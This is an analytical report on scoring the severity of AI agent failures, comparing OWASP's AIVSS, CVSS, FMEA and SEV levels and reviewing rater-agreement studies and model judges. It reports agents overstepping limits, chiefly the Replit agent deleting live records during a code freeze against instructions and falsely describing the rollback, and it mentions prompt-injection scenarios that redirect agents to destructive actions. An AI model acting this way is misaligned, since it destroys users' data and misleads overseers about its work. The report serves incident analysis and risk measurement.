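Human approval is the most obvious safeguard for an agent, but its effect on the score depends on where the scorer enters it. If a person must approve every action, the autonomy factor falls from 1 to 0. In the tool-misuse example, this lowers the factor sum from 9.0 to 8.0, but the final score stays at 9.9. If the scorer instead enters the same approval step as a strong mitigation, the score is 6.6. Both entries describe the control correctly, so two careful scorers could differ by 3.3 points.

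### From version 0.5 to version 0.8

In version 0.5 of AIVSS, OWASP asked for comments and planned to publish version 1.0 soon. It instead released version 0.8, after more than 1,000 public comments, with what it describes as an updated quantitative model. Companies should therefore recalculate their version 0.5 scores before comparing them with new ones, and any published AIVSS score should include its version number.

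The list of ten risks has the same order in both versions, from tool misuse down to goal manipulation. In version 0.5, OWASP said the order reflected the risk scores. In version 0.8, it says the order reflects expert-assessed severity, and the example scores no longer follow it. The highest score, 10.0, belongs to the fourth risk, the exploitation of agents that coordinate others. The eighth, a compromised software library, scores 9.7, the same as the second, an agent that keeps administrator credentials it should have lost. This is reasonable because each score applies to one invented scenario and can't represent a whole category. A company should therefore score its own flaw instead of copying the example score for "tool misuse" into its records.

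### Scoring the Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted live records during a code freeze, though nobody had attacked the platform. An engineer can still answer CVSS's questions about the damage. Confidentiality is None because nobody reported a leak. Integrity and availability are High because the agent destroyed records that the application needed, at least until the rollback. If the database counts as part of the vulnerable system, no other system was damaged.

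The five questions about the attack have no true answers:

- Attack vector describes how remote the attacker can be, but the agent was already working inside the platform.
- Attack complexity describes the defences that an attacker must overcome. The only one was an instruction, and the agent didn't need any skill to ignore it.
- Attack requirements cover special conditions outside the attacker's control. The shared database was a condition of the damage, but it was also Replit's normal arrangement at the time.
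- Privileges required describes the access an attacker needs beforehand. The agent had all the access it needed because the platform gave it that access.
- User interaction describes whether a person other than the attacker has to take part. Lemkin was using the agent, but he had told it to change nothing.

CVSS doesn't allow blanks, so the engineer has to invent an attacker or give up on scoring. The next table shows three ways to proceed. All three use the default threat multiplier and mitigation factor, and a factor sum of 6.5, which is a fair estimate for an agent that writes code and has full control of a database.

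| What the engineer assumes | CVSS | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no vulnerability, so the CVSS score is 0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | Medium |
| The agent is like an insider with high privileges on the internal network | 6.9 | 8.9 | High |
| Anyone on the internet could cause the deletion without an account | 8.8 | 9.6 | Critical |

The middle row has the same CVSS answers as OWASP's example of a water-treatment agent that acts on false data from an infected laptop. Oddly, the formula turns the top row's CVSS score of zero into a Medium score because the agent is powerful. The same event and the same agent can thus fall into three different bands, depending on what the scorer assumes about an attacker, even though there was none.

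The threat multiplier and the mitigation factor are no easier to choose. Nobody had exploited anything, so a multiplier of 0.50 seems right, but the deletion had happened, which is better evidence than any demonstration. The freeze could count as an ineffective mitigation, which leaves the score unchanged. It could also count as a partial mitigation, since OWASP includes measures that aren't reliably enforceable in that category. The platform's score in the middle row would then fall from 8.9 to 7.3, even though the agent ignored the instruction.

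A forced score also loses the most useful facts about the case. None of the eleven answers records that the agent broke an explicit instruction or that it generated a false claim about the rollback. The Base score would be the same whether the records were recovered the next day or never, because Recovery is a Supplemental metric. Someone who later read the score without the history would probably look for an attack route to block, such as network access or a stolen account, whereas Replit's main repair was to separate two databases.

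### A tool for security weaknesses

Defenders of AIVSS can reply that the Replit deletion is the wrong test. OWASP describes the framework as a way to score security risks, and says the scores should be one of many inputs into a company's risk management. Not being able to score a warehouse fire isn't considered a flaw in CVSS. An engineer can get an AIVSS score from the Replit case by looking for a weakness that an attacker could use, such as the agent obeying hidden text in a web page or file that tells it to delete a live database. That weakness involves an attacker, a route and a level of access, so all eleven questions can be answered. Safeguards against it, such as narrower permissions and separate databases, would also have prevented the accident.

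This reply works well for CVSS, which FIRST has always described as a scale for vulnerabilities, but only partly for AIVSS, because OWASP includes accidents among the risks it sets out to score. In one of its tool misuse scenarios, a trading agent misunderstands an instruction and starts making unauthorised high-risk trades. In another, an agent either misreads an instruction or follows a planted one, then uses its legitimate permissions destructively, for example by treating "clear cache" as an order to delete the root directory. OWASP's references for the same risk include a 2025 article in The Register about a Google coding platform that deleted an entire drive.

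OWASP's scored examples avoid the difficulty by adding a person who could exploit the error. In its example of an access-control violation, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and uses them. The scenario mentions no attacker, but the explanation of the CVSS answers refers to one with an ordinary account. The example of the missing logs begins with a programming error, and its explanation refers to a standard user who can trigger the unlogged actions. Both additions are plausible, but they make the score measure what a hostile person could do with the error instead of the error itself.

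A CVSS score is appropriate if the team can name who would exploit the flaw and how they would reach it. AIVSS can then add a rough indication of how much the agent's capabilities worsen the flaw. If the team can't do this without inventing an attacker, as with the refund agent's double payments, it should grade the event with a SEV level and the failure mode with an FMEA. Some flaws will need both, such as the payment timeout once a fraudster can trigger it on purpose.

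## Whether raters agree on a severity grade

The AIVSS grade for the Replit deletion depended on what the scorer assumed about an attacker. SEV levels and FMEA ratings don't depend on assumptions about an attacker, but someone still has to judge whether a failure is "major" or rates a 7. If raters often disagree, a rise in SEV 1s may only be due to a stricter reviewer joining the rota. Researchers test for this by having several raters grade the same cases independently, then comparing the grades.

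### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases to which two raters give the same grade. It is easy to understand, but it makes raters look more consistent than they are when one grade is far more common than the others. Suppose two reviewers each read 100 reports about an agent and mark every incident as severe or not severe. If each marks five as severe and only one incident is on both lists, their percentage agreement is still 92%.

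| | Second reviewer: severe | Second reviewer: not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: severe | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| First reviewer: not severe | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 92 of 100 incidents. But of the nine incidents that at least one of them rated severe, both rated only one severe. A third reviewer who marked every incident "not severe" without reading any reports would agree with each of them on 95.

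Cohen's kappa (κ) removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each reviewer handed out the same number of severe marks at random. Two random marks are both "severe" with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and both "not severe" with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so pₑ is 0.905. Then

κ = (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

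A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The third reviewer's kappa is exactly 0.

Kappa depends on how common severe cases are as well as on the raters' skill. Suppose two reviewers each recognise 90% of the severe incidents, wrongly mark 5% of the others as severe, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is about 0.72 if half the incidents are severe, but about 0.41 if only 5% are. A company therefore can't rank its teams of reviewers by kappa unless they see a similar mix of incidents, and it should always publish the table of counts as well.

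Ordinary kappa also ignores the order of the grades, so a SEV 1 against a SEV 2 counts as just as bad a disagreement as a SEV 1 against a SEV 4. Weighted kappa charges more for larger gaps:

weighted κ = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

In weighted kappa, a three-level disagreement counts three times as much as a one-level disagreement under linear weights and nine times as much under quadratic weights. The choice of weights can change how agreement is classified. In *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems while they run, two raters graded seven items on a four-point scale, matching on five and differing by one level on the other two. Kappa is 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights, so on Landis and Koch's 1977 scale the agreement is "moderate" without weights and "substantial"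 with either kind. The sample was so small that changing a single rating would move the quadratic figure by about 0.13.

Quadratic weights treat every one-step disagreement as equally minor, which doesn't always suit SEV levels. If only a SEV 2 or worse pages anyone, a dispute between SEV 2 and SEV 3 matters more than one between SEV 1 and SEV 2.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) compares disagreements instead of agreements:

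α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

It works with any number of raters, allows for missing grades and can account for the distance between levels. For the two reviewers above, it is also about 0.16. Fleiss' kappa extends the unweighted kappa to three or more raters.

### Analysts, hospital teams and bug reporters

CVSS scorers answer fixed questions, so they should agree more than people who pick a level by feel. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested this on 196 people who had an average of 6.5 years' experience scoring vulnerabilities with CVSS. Each scored four of eight flaws with version 3.1. The researchers chose common kinds of flaw that experienced scorers said often cause arguments.

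One of the flaws lets an attacker store a malicious script on a website, where it runs whenever someone opens the page. FIRST's published examples treat opening the page as user interaction, but only 58% of the participants did. Participants also split roughly 60 to 40 on the Scope question, which version 4.0 no longer includes, for every flaw on which the researchers analysed it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their four flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them. Among them, 68% put at least one repeated flaw in a different severity band than before. Of the 118 repeated scores, 51 (43%) changed band, 27 up and 24 down, so the participants hadn't simply become stricter. These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary flaws, because the researchers picked two of the four repeated flaws for having caused more disagreement the first time, and the other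 two were missing precautions that arguably aren't vulnerabilities.

One participant commented that they thought such a missing precaution deserved a Low score and arbitrarily chose the Physical attack vector to get one. This suggests how a formula can hide a personal judgement. An engineer who has to invent an attacker to score an agent's accident can also choose inputs that fit a preconceived score, without noticing.

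FMEA gives teams even more freedom, since they decide what to rate as well as how to rate it. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises a 2009 study by Shebl, Franklin and Barber in which two hospital teams separately analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed about 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, about a fifth of all the failures named. One team's risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518. The teams disagreed about the five most important failures, and only nine of their recommendations matched, out of 26 from one team and 39 from the other.

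With only two teams, the study can't show how large such differences usually are. The totals also exaggerate the disagreement about severity, because they combine three ratings and come from different lists. But the hospitals belonged to the same trust, and a manager who had commissioned only one analysis would have had no reason to doubt it. Team members also disagree among themselves. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found considerable variation in members' scores, and which failures ranked highest depended on how the scores were combined.

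Bug trackers provide a natural experiment because people often report the same fault independently. Tian, Ali and colleagues (2015), in *On the unreliability of bug severity data*, collected reports that developers had marked as duplicates in three open-source projects. They left out the default label, "normal", which many reporters never change. They counted a report as inconsistent if any other report of the same bug had a different severity.

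| Project | Duplicate reports | Inconsistent severity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenOffice | 422 | 28.9% |
| Mozilla | 1,471 | 36.6% |
| Eclipse | 4,965 | 50.8% |

Across all three projects in this study, about 46% of duplicate reports have inconsistent severities. The often-quoted figure of 51%, which *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) repeats, is for Eclipse alone. Tian and Ali also read a sample of 437 groups of inconsistent duplicates and judged that 95% of the groups described a single problem, so mistaken matches explain little of the disagreement. In some cases, the same person had reported the same bug twice with different severities.

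### Agreement on the type of an agent's failure

In each of several 2026 studies, multiple people independently labeled the same agent failures. *AgentRx* uses runs from three sources, including the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* covers agents that carry out research projects, and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* covers agents' attempts at tasks from many benchmarks. *Repair or Resample?* and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* cover groups of agents that work together. *ATBench* focuses on unsafe runs, and *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* focuses on failures that appear in GitHub projects and the research literature.

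| Source | Raters and cases | What they labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentRx* | Three raters, 30 runs | Type of the critical failure | Average κ 0.89 |
| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | Three experts, 50 runs | Type of failure | κ 0.85 in the last of five rounds |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | Two rounds of annotation | Which of 18 failure descriptions applied | Pooled κ 0.66 |
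| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | Two raters, 200 GitHub items and 80 literature records | Type of failure | κ 0.65 (GitHub), 0.72 (literature) |
| *Repair or Resample?* | Three raters, 536 failures | Exact set of categories | Fleiss' κ 0.57 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Three raters, failed runs | Agent responsible; step where the failure began | α 0.72; 0.64 |
| *ATBench* | Three raters, 50 unsafe runs | Failure mode; kind of harm | 67%; 85% average match with audited labels |

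All these raters identified what went wrong, where it began or what kind of harm it could do, but none graded how bad it was. MAST, the taxonomy of multi-agent failures that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, also sorts failures by kind. A high agreement figure in the table is therefore very weak evidence that raters would agree on severity. Two people could agree completely that the Replit agent ran a destructive command during a freeze, yet one could call it a SEV 1 and the other a SEV 3.

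Much of the variation in the table comes from how hard the raters' task was. In *AgentRx*, raters chose one of several mutually exclusive categories for the single critical failure in each run. In *Repair or Resample?*, raters could choose several categories for each failure and agreed only if their sets were identical. Pairs of raters agreed on about 65% of the failures, and all three agreed on 52%. The same raters agreed much more on the kind of step at which the failure occurred, with a kappa of 0.81.

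Agreement also depends on practice and discussion. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, the first attempt at labelling produced a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4, because raters interpreted the finer categories differently and many cases were borderline. Reporting only the final kappa makes a taxonomy look easier to apply than it was.

### Agreement on severity itself

The closest evidence on severity suggests that it's harder to agree on than type. For *ICAT* (2026), a test of how well AI models predict physical accidents, three people judged whether each case began in the right state, whether the triggering event took place and what score the outcome should get. Kappa was 0.93 for the starting state, 0.89 for the triggering event and 0.72 for the outcome score. The outcome score had the lowest kappa even with quadratic weights, which count small disagreements less than large ones.

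*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) gives similar evidence. Two coders independently labelled 150 incidents in which AI had affected children. Their agreement was acceptable on the category of harm but only moderate on the failure mode and on a yes-or-no flag for the worst cases.

The most discouraging result comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the severity of potential harm from an AI system's behaviour. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the cases, was 0.19 for a single rater. Krippendorff's alpha was almost exactly 0. Averaging the three experts' ratings raised the correlation to 0.41, and at that rate it would take about seven experts to reach 0.60, the paper's threshold for good reliability. Even then the average could mislead,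 because the experts disagreed systematically. When one scored high, the others tended to score low. They also disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes.

Deciding when to interrupt an agent is a related judgment. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people used the same written criteria to decide which of an agent's 56 actions called for an intervention. They flagged eight, six and fifteen actions, and no action was on all three lists. Two of the raters had no flagged action in common. Those two still agreed on 35 of the 56 actions (63%) because neither flagged them, but their kappa was −0.18.

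Two of these studies concern what people think of an AI system's behaviour, and the agent study concerns timing. None of them had several people grade the severity of the same agent incidents, a test a company would want before comparing SEV counts between teams. Until a company has measured how often its reviewers agree about severity, it would be wise to assume that they agree less often than the type studies suggest.

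### Language models as raters

Many benchmarks already use a language model to grade agents' runs. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton use one to look for rule violations, such as exposing personal data or performing a destructive operation. They weight each task with a violation by its most severe one, using 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Their safety score is 1 minus the risk, which is the probability of a violation times its average severity.

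If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of its tasks and every violation is of medium severity, its safety score is 0.95. If the grading model rated every violation as high instead, the score would be 0.90 and the estimated risk would double from 0.05 to 0.10, although the agent had behaved the same way. Validating such a score therefore requires comparing the model's severity grades with people's, as well as checking that the model finds the violations.

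Published checks of model judges mostly test whether they identify the type of failure rather than its severity, and the results vary widely. In *CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents that work together, a model's labels matched those of human experts in 48 of 50 runs. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, kappa between a person and a model was 0.72 for the literature and 0.81 for GitHub. The best model tested on *ATBench* identified the failure mode in 16.5% of cases, compared with 67% for the human raters. A judge's success on one taxonomy is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

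Changes to a judge's instructions can also have large effects. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reports that the final version of its judge had a pooled kappa of 0.51 against human labels, compared with 0.66 between people. For timeouts, where an agent runs out of time, the original description gave a kappa of 0.48. When the researchers added elaborate instructions to rank timeouts above other failures, kappa fell to 0 because the judge never chose that type.

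That judge graded timeouts with perfect consistency, but its grades were useless. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too low is consistent too. Running a judge twice and getting the same answer shows that its errors aren't random, but it can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time.

Judges built on different models can make the same mistake. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grade 188 runs in which an attacker had tried to hijack an agent. The scale ran from L0, no harm, to L6, a chain of increasingly harmful actions. The three judges agreed closely (alpha = 0.91), but all of them graded every L6 chain as L4, so a majority vote would not have corrected the error. They recognised the worst single action, such as sending data to an outsider, but missed the escalation that followed.

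The standard in this experiment was a program that applied the author's own rules, so the result doesn't show whether people would have done better. But the judges had the same definition of L6 in their instructions, so their mistake was more than a difference of opinion. There were few such chains, and half of the sample was harmless runs, so the errors hardly reduced the alpha. As in the example of the 100 incidents, the overall figure was good even though the judges failed on the rare cases that mattered most.

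Tian and colleagues suggest that a fairer way to judge an automated grader is to compare its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. They argue that nobody should expect a model to do better than humans who can't agree on a problem's severity. If two reviewers disagree on a third of cases, a model that always agrees with one of them has only learned that reviewer's habits.

Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) review ways to automate FMEA in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*. They expect language models and other AI techniques to speed up the ranking of failures, but observe that they often lack transparency. This matters for severity because a team can't settle a disagreement with a judge that gives only a number. If the judge must give a reason with every grade, reviewers can at least check that reason against the log.

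### Why people grade differently

Missing facts are an obvious cause of disagreement. In the study of CVSS users, participants commented 67 times that they lacked the context to answer the questions about damage, for example because they didn't know what data was at risk. On the day of the Replit deletion, two careful reviewers might have disagreed only because one had read the rollback guide. But missing facts can't be the whole explanation, because the questions that divided the CVSS users (Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope) drew only 20 such comments in total.

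Many disagreements are about harm that didn't happen. If a fraudster tests the refund agent with a €5 request, one reviewer will grade the €5 and another the €20,000 that the fraudster could have taken with the same trick. Reviewers who agree to grade the potential loss still have to decide how bad a case to assume. FIRST's rule of a reasonable worst case narrows the range, but people can still differ about what is reasonable.

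Knowing the outcome, by contrast, lowers severity grades. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the severity scores of their two hospital teams with those that staff had given to real incidents involving the same antibiotics. Thirteen incidents from a three-year period matched a failure the teams had listed. Staff had graded all of them "no harm" or "minor harm". The teams had mostly scored the corresponding failures between 5 and 7, and gave three of them an 8, meaning a major injury.

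Shebl and colleagues suggest that the staff had seen what happened to the patient, while the teams had to imagine it and perhaps presumed the worst. The sample is tiny and the two groups used different scales, but the explanation is plausible and applies directly to agents. A reviewer who knows that Replit's data was recovered will find it hard to grade the deletion as someone would have before the recovery. If one team reviews its incidents the same day and another waits a month, the second team's agents will probably look safer.

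A rater's job and training also affect the grade. The mental-health experts disagreed in consistent ways that reflected different schools of clinical thinking. If an agent shows a customer someone else's order, a security engineer may see a data breach where a support manager sees one annoyed customer. An employee whose bonus depends on keeping the number of SEV 1s low also has a reason to choose SEV 2. But role can't explain why the reporters graded the same bug differently on two occasions, or why the CVSS users changed their own scores.

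Those cases suggest that the definitions allow more than one answer. Raters can't apply a word like "major" consistently without knowing where it begins. In *Repair or Resample?*, the category for agents that repeated themselves or stopped making progress had a kappa of 0.37. It accounted for 86 of the 123 category labels that the researchers had to add when they settled the final annotations. In response, they wrote an explicit rule for when the category applies.

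### What reduces disagreement

The best-supported remedy is to write down decision rules, try them on real cases and revise them where people disagree. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 incidents in services that run AI models, did this for root causes. Two raters labelled about a fifth of the incidents with a draft rulebook, resolved their differences and updated the rules. When the researchers later relabelled 31 incidents, kappa was 0.89. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, agreement rose from 0.3–0.4 to between 0.61 and 0.79, depending on the question. The later scores are fairly convincing because they come from a newcomer who practised on separate cases and then labelled without seeing the earlier labels.

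Neither study measured severity or included a comparison group without the rules, so part of the improvement may have come from practice. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* also found that its experts agreed more easily on failures that leave physical evidence, such as code that contradicts the final report, than on those that require judging the agent's thinking. Severity rules will probably work best when they refer to something raters can check in the log. "Did the agent change data that no backup covers?" is a better question than "Was the damage serious?", and a decision tree is a series of such questions.

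Among the CVSS users, years of experience with the scale made no measurable difference to accuracy. Neither did FIRST's training courses, although very few participants had attended one. People who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. This was a survey, not an experiment, so careful people may simply be more likely to look things up. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

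Anchored examples, which tie each level to a concrete case, are a popular recommendation with surprisingly little direct evidence behind them. The raters for *ICAT* chose from fixed outcome scores and reached a weighted kappa of 0.72, but nobody graded the same cases without the anchors. The script flaw in the CVSS study shows the main limitation. FIRST had published a worked example that settled the question, yet 42% of the participants gave the opposite answer, and about 30% had never read the documentation. A company should therefore put its examples on the form where responders choose a level. For the refund agent, a few lines would do:

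- SEV 3: one customer receives €80 twice.
- SEV 2: duplicate payments go to more than a hundred customers, or the shop has to suspend automatic refunds.
- SEV 1: the agent deletes customer accounts, or shows one customer's data to another.

Discussion also helps, and Ashley and Armitage favour scoring by consensus because it brings people's reasons into the open. But a unanimous grade is poor evidence that the scale is reliable. The raters in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* began with an alpha of 0.64 on the step where a failure started and reached complete agreement after talking through their differences. Each hospital team produced a single finished analysis, but the two analyses had little in common. Consensus also takes a lot of staff time. Westgard quotes an estimate of 96 hours for a typical FMEA in health care, so a team might reserve joint grading for incidents that someone has marked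 SEV 1 or SEV 2.

Any company can measure its own reviewers' agreement with little effort. Two people separately regrade about forty past incidents from the same timelines, then compare answers. The sample should include every serious incident, because a random sample of forty might contain only one or two. Owiredu-Ashley similarly chose all 94 runs with any harmful effect or attempt and an equal number without. If the company uses a model as a judge, the model should grade the same forty incidents, and the reviewers should read every case where it disagrees with both of them.

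## Ranking, adding and averaging severity scores

Even if two reviewers gave identical grades to all forty incidents, their company could still draw a false conclusion from the grades. Managers usually want one figure per team or agent, so they average the grades, add them up or multiply them by something else. Whether these calculations are meaningful depends on what kind of numbers the grades are.

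### Four kinds of scale

Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, credit the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens with coining the terms nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio in the early 1940s. A nominal scale only names things, as Microsoft's nine categories of agent incident do. An ordinal scale also ranks them, as SEV levels do. An interval scale has equal distances between neighbouring points but an arbitrary zero, so 20°C is ten degrees warmer than 10°C but not twice as hot. A ratio scale has a true zero as well as equal distances, so a loss of €200 is twice a loss of €100. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal.

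| Scale | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Category of incident | Counting cases, finding the most common category |
| Ordinal | SEV level | Also ranking cases and finding the middle one (the median) |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Also subtracting and averaging |
| Ratio | Loss in euros | Also adding up, multiplying and saying "twice as much" |

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains the principle behind the list. Inches and centimetres are both legitimate units of length, so Stevens argued that people should use only statistics that survive a change from one to the other. For an ordinal scale, any new numbering that keeps the order is legitimate, so a company could number its levels 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 5 and 80.

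Suppose one team has a SEV 1 and two SEV 3s in a month, and another has three SEV 2s. The first team's average level is 2.33 and the second's is 2.0. Lower numbers are more serious, so the second team looks worse. But if a SEV 3 costs about €100, a SEV 2 about €1,000 and a SEV 1 about €100,000, the first team lost about €100,200 and the second about €3,000.

The median is SEV 3 for the first team and SEV 2 for the second, and renumbering the levels would not change which level it falls on. The median is therefore valid for this scale, but it is a poor guide here because it ignores the one incident that mattered.

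### Whether the rules are too strict

Velleman and Wilkinson object to Stevens's scheme. They argue that its users, including designers of statistical software, have not dealt with criticisms as old as the scheme itself and have ignored decades of progress in data analysis.

Everyday practice partly supports the objection. Universities average exam marks, and the averages are informative, although nobody has shown that the gap between 50 and 60 equals the gap between 80 and 90. If a company's average SEV level gets sharply worse in the month after it replaces an agent's model, its engineers should investigate, even if nobody has shown that the levels are evenly spaced.

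Admittedly, a statistic can be useful even if its scale is imperfect. But a conclusion drawn from it should at least hold when the severity levels are given other reasonable numbers in the same order, which is easy to check. Conclusions based on the popular scores for agent failures often do badly on this test.

### The RPN: equal products, unlike risks

The risk priority number multiplies three ordinal ratings, so the ranking it produces depends partly on the numbers chosen for the levels. On the refund shop's sheet, double payments scored 168 and deletion of the customer ledger scored 140. If the shop had numbered its worst severity level 15 instead of 10, the levels would be in the same order, but deleting the ledger would score 210 and rank first.

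Very different failures can also have the same product. An agent that occasionally deletes a database might rate 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 4 for detection, which gives 120. An agent that misspells customers' names in nearly every reply might rate 2, 10 and 6, which also gives 120. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, 24 give 120, and their severity ratings range from 2 to 10.

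The scale from 1 to 1,000 is coarser than it looks, because only 120 of those numbers can occur as a product of three ratings. No product can have a prime factor above 7, and none falls between 900 and 1,000. Raising severity by one step adds 100 to the product if the other two ratings are both 10, but only 1 if they are both 1.

Multiplying is particularly odd for occurrence, because each step on an occurrence scale usually multiplies the failure rate. Suppose each step on the shop's scale triples the rate. A failure that moves from 2 to 4 then happens nine times as often, yet its RPN only doubles. If each step on all three scales multiplied the risk by the same factor, the team should add the ratings instead. The ledger would then score 19 and the double payments 17, which again reverses the order.

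Sorting failures by RPN is reasonable for a sheet of ten rows that someone reads in full, because an experienced team can notice when the order is silly. It is less reasonable when a company acts only on scores above a cut-off, such as 100. A failure with severity 10, occurrence 1 and detection 10 scores 100, so the rule would let the team ignore a catastrophe that no check could catch, while a middling failure rated 5, 5 and 5 scores 125 and gets attention.

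Adding RPNs makes things worse, because the total also grows with the number of rows a team writes.

### CVSS: from an equation to a ranking

CVSS version 3.1 had a similar but less visible fault in the numbers its equation used for ordered answers. For the attack vector, Network counted as 0.85, Adjacent as 0.62, Local as 0.55 and Physical as 0.20, so the step from Local to Physical was five times as large as the step from Adjacent to Local. The equation then multiplied the attack vector's number by three others, for complexity, privileges and user interaction. Most people would accept the order of the four answers, but the sizes of the steps need evidence, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon criticised the equation for lacking it.

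For version 4.0, FIRST had its experts rank groups of vulnerabilities, then spread the groups over the scores available in each band. This answers much of the objection, because the order now comes from people who compared whole cases instead of from multiplying assumed numbers.

Expert comparisons show which of two flaws is worse but not by how much, so they don't make the scores cardinal. The distance between 7.5 and 8.5 partly reflects how many groups had to fit into the High band, so there is no reason to think it equals the distance between 3.5 and 4.5.

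An average CVSS score would be misleading even if the distances were equal. The refund agent's two flaws score 8.7 and 6.9, an average of 7.8. If a tester finds three more flaws that score 2.0 each, the average falls to 4.3, and the agent appears to have gone from High to Medium because the tester found more problems. The same would happen with losses in euros, so the problem is averaging over flaws, not the scale.

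### AIVSS and its own warning

OWASP rightly tells users of AIVSS not to average its scores, because they are not interval data. It explains that the gap between 5.0 and 6.0 doesn't represent the same difference in real-world impact as the gap between 9.0 and 10.0. OWASP also says the scores are ordinal because AIVSS can rank flaws in a different order than CVSS does, but this reasoning is confused, since a scale of any type can reorder flaws.

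The formula does arithmetic on its inputs, which OWASP forbids for its outputs. The technical appendix calls the factor ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1 an "ordinal scale", but the method adds ten of them together. Two partial ratings therefore equal one full rating, so an agent with limited tools and limited memory counts the same as one with unlimited tools and no memory. The rest of the formula also subtracts, multiplies and adds, and each of these steps requires the distances between values to be meaningful.

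Counting a partial rating as 0.5 affects the results. If it counted as 0.4, cascading failures would score 9.2 and impersonation 9.3, and the one reordering among OWASP's ten examples would disappear. Both values keep the ratings themselves in the same order.

Changing the value of a partial rating can also change a failure's severity band. If partial ratings count as 0.6, the poisoned-memory example rises from 8.9 to 9.0 and becomes Critical. If they count as 0.3, goal manipulation falls from 7.1 to 6.9 and becomes Medium. OWASP has presented no evidence that a partly autonomous agent carries half the extra risk of a fully autonomous one, rather than a third or three-quarters.

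OWASP recommends reading the scores by severity band. It treats 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical, but considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because it crosses from Medium to High. Treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent is sensible, but the rule gives the boundary between bands too much weight. Under it, a flaw at 7.0 ties with one at 8.9 yet ranks above one at 6.9.

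Any system of severity bands needs cut-offs, and a single judgement can move an AIVSS score across one. In the goal-manipulation example, rating autonomy 0 instead of 0.5 lowers the score from 7.1 to 6.7. That one-step change on one of ten factors moves the score by 0.4, the same as the gap between 6.8 and 7.2. A company with two flaws scored 6.8 and 7.2 should therefore look at both rather than take the scores as proof that one is worse.

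OWASP also averages rankings in its own appendix. In December 2025 it asked contributors to rank the ten agent risks by severity, and it reports that the average scores spanned only 31% of the possible range. It takes this narrow spread as support for treating the risks as tightly connected, but disagreement among contributors would also narrow the spread. If half of them ranked a risk first and half ranked it last, its average would be about the same as that of a risk everyone ranked fifth or sixth. Readers could tell these cases apart from the number of contributors who gave each rank.

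### The Princeton harm score

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that separates harmless failures from disastrous ones. They give the example of two file-management agents that each succeed on 80% of tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. No user would rate these agents as equal, but they get the same accuracy score.

Their harm score works in three steps:

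1. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the record of each task and rates every error from 0 to 10.
2. Scores from 1.5 to 5.5 count as low severity, with a weight of 0.25. Scores above 5.5 and up to 8 count as medium, with 0.5, and higher scores count as high, with 1.0.
3. Each task with a violation gets the weight of its worst one. The harm score is 1 minus the average weight over those tasks.

A high harm score therefore means mild violations, which is easy to misread. The severity labels can also mislead, because the judge's instructions use different labels from the calculation. An error the judge labels "high", such as exposing personal data, counts as medium in the calculation, and one it labels "critical", such as destroying data, counts as high. With these weights, two tasks with low-severity violations count as much as one in which the agent exposes a customer's details.

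Taking the worst violation per task prevents a task with many small errors from outweighing one with a single severe error. But an agent that leaks data and then deletes it gets the same weight for that task as an agent that only deletes it.

The safety score also counts how often violations occur. If V of N tasks have a violation and their weights add up to W, the number of violating tasks cancels out:

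safety = 1 − (V/N) × (W/V) = 1 − W/N

The score is simply 1 minus the total weight per task, so everything depends on adding up the weights.

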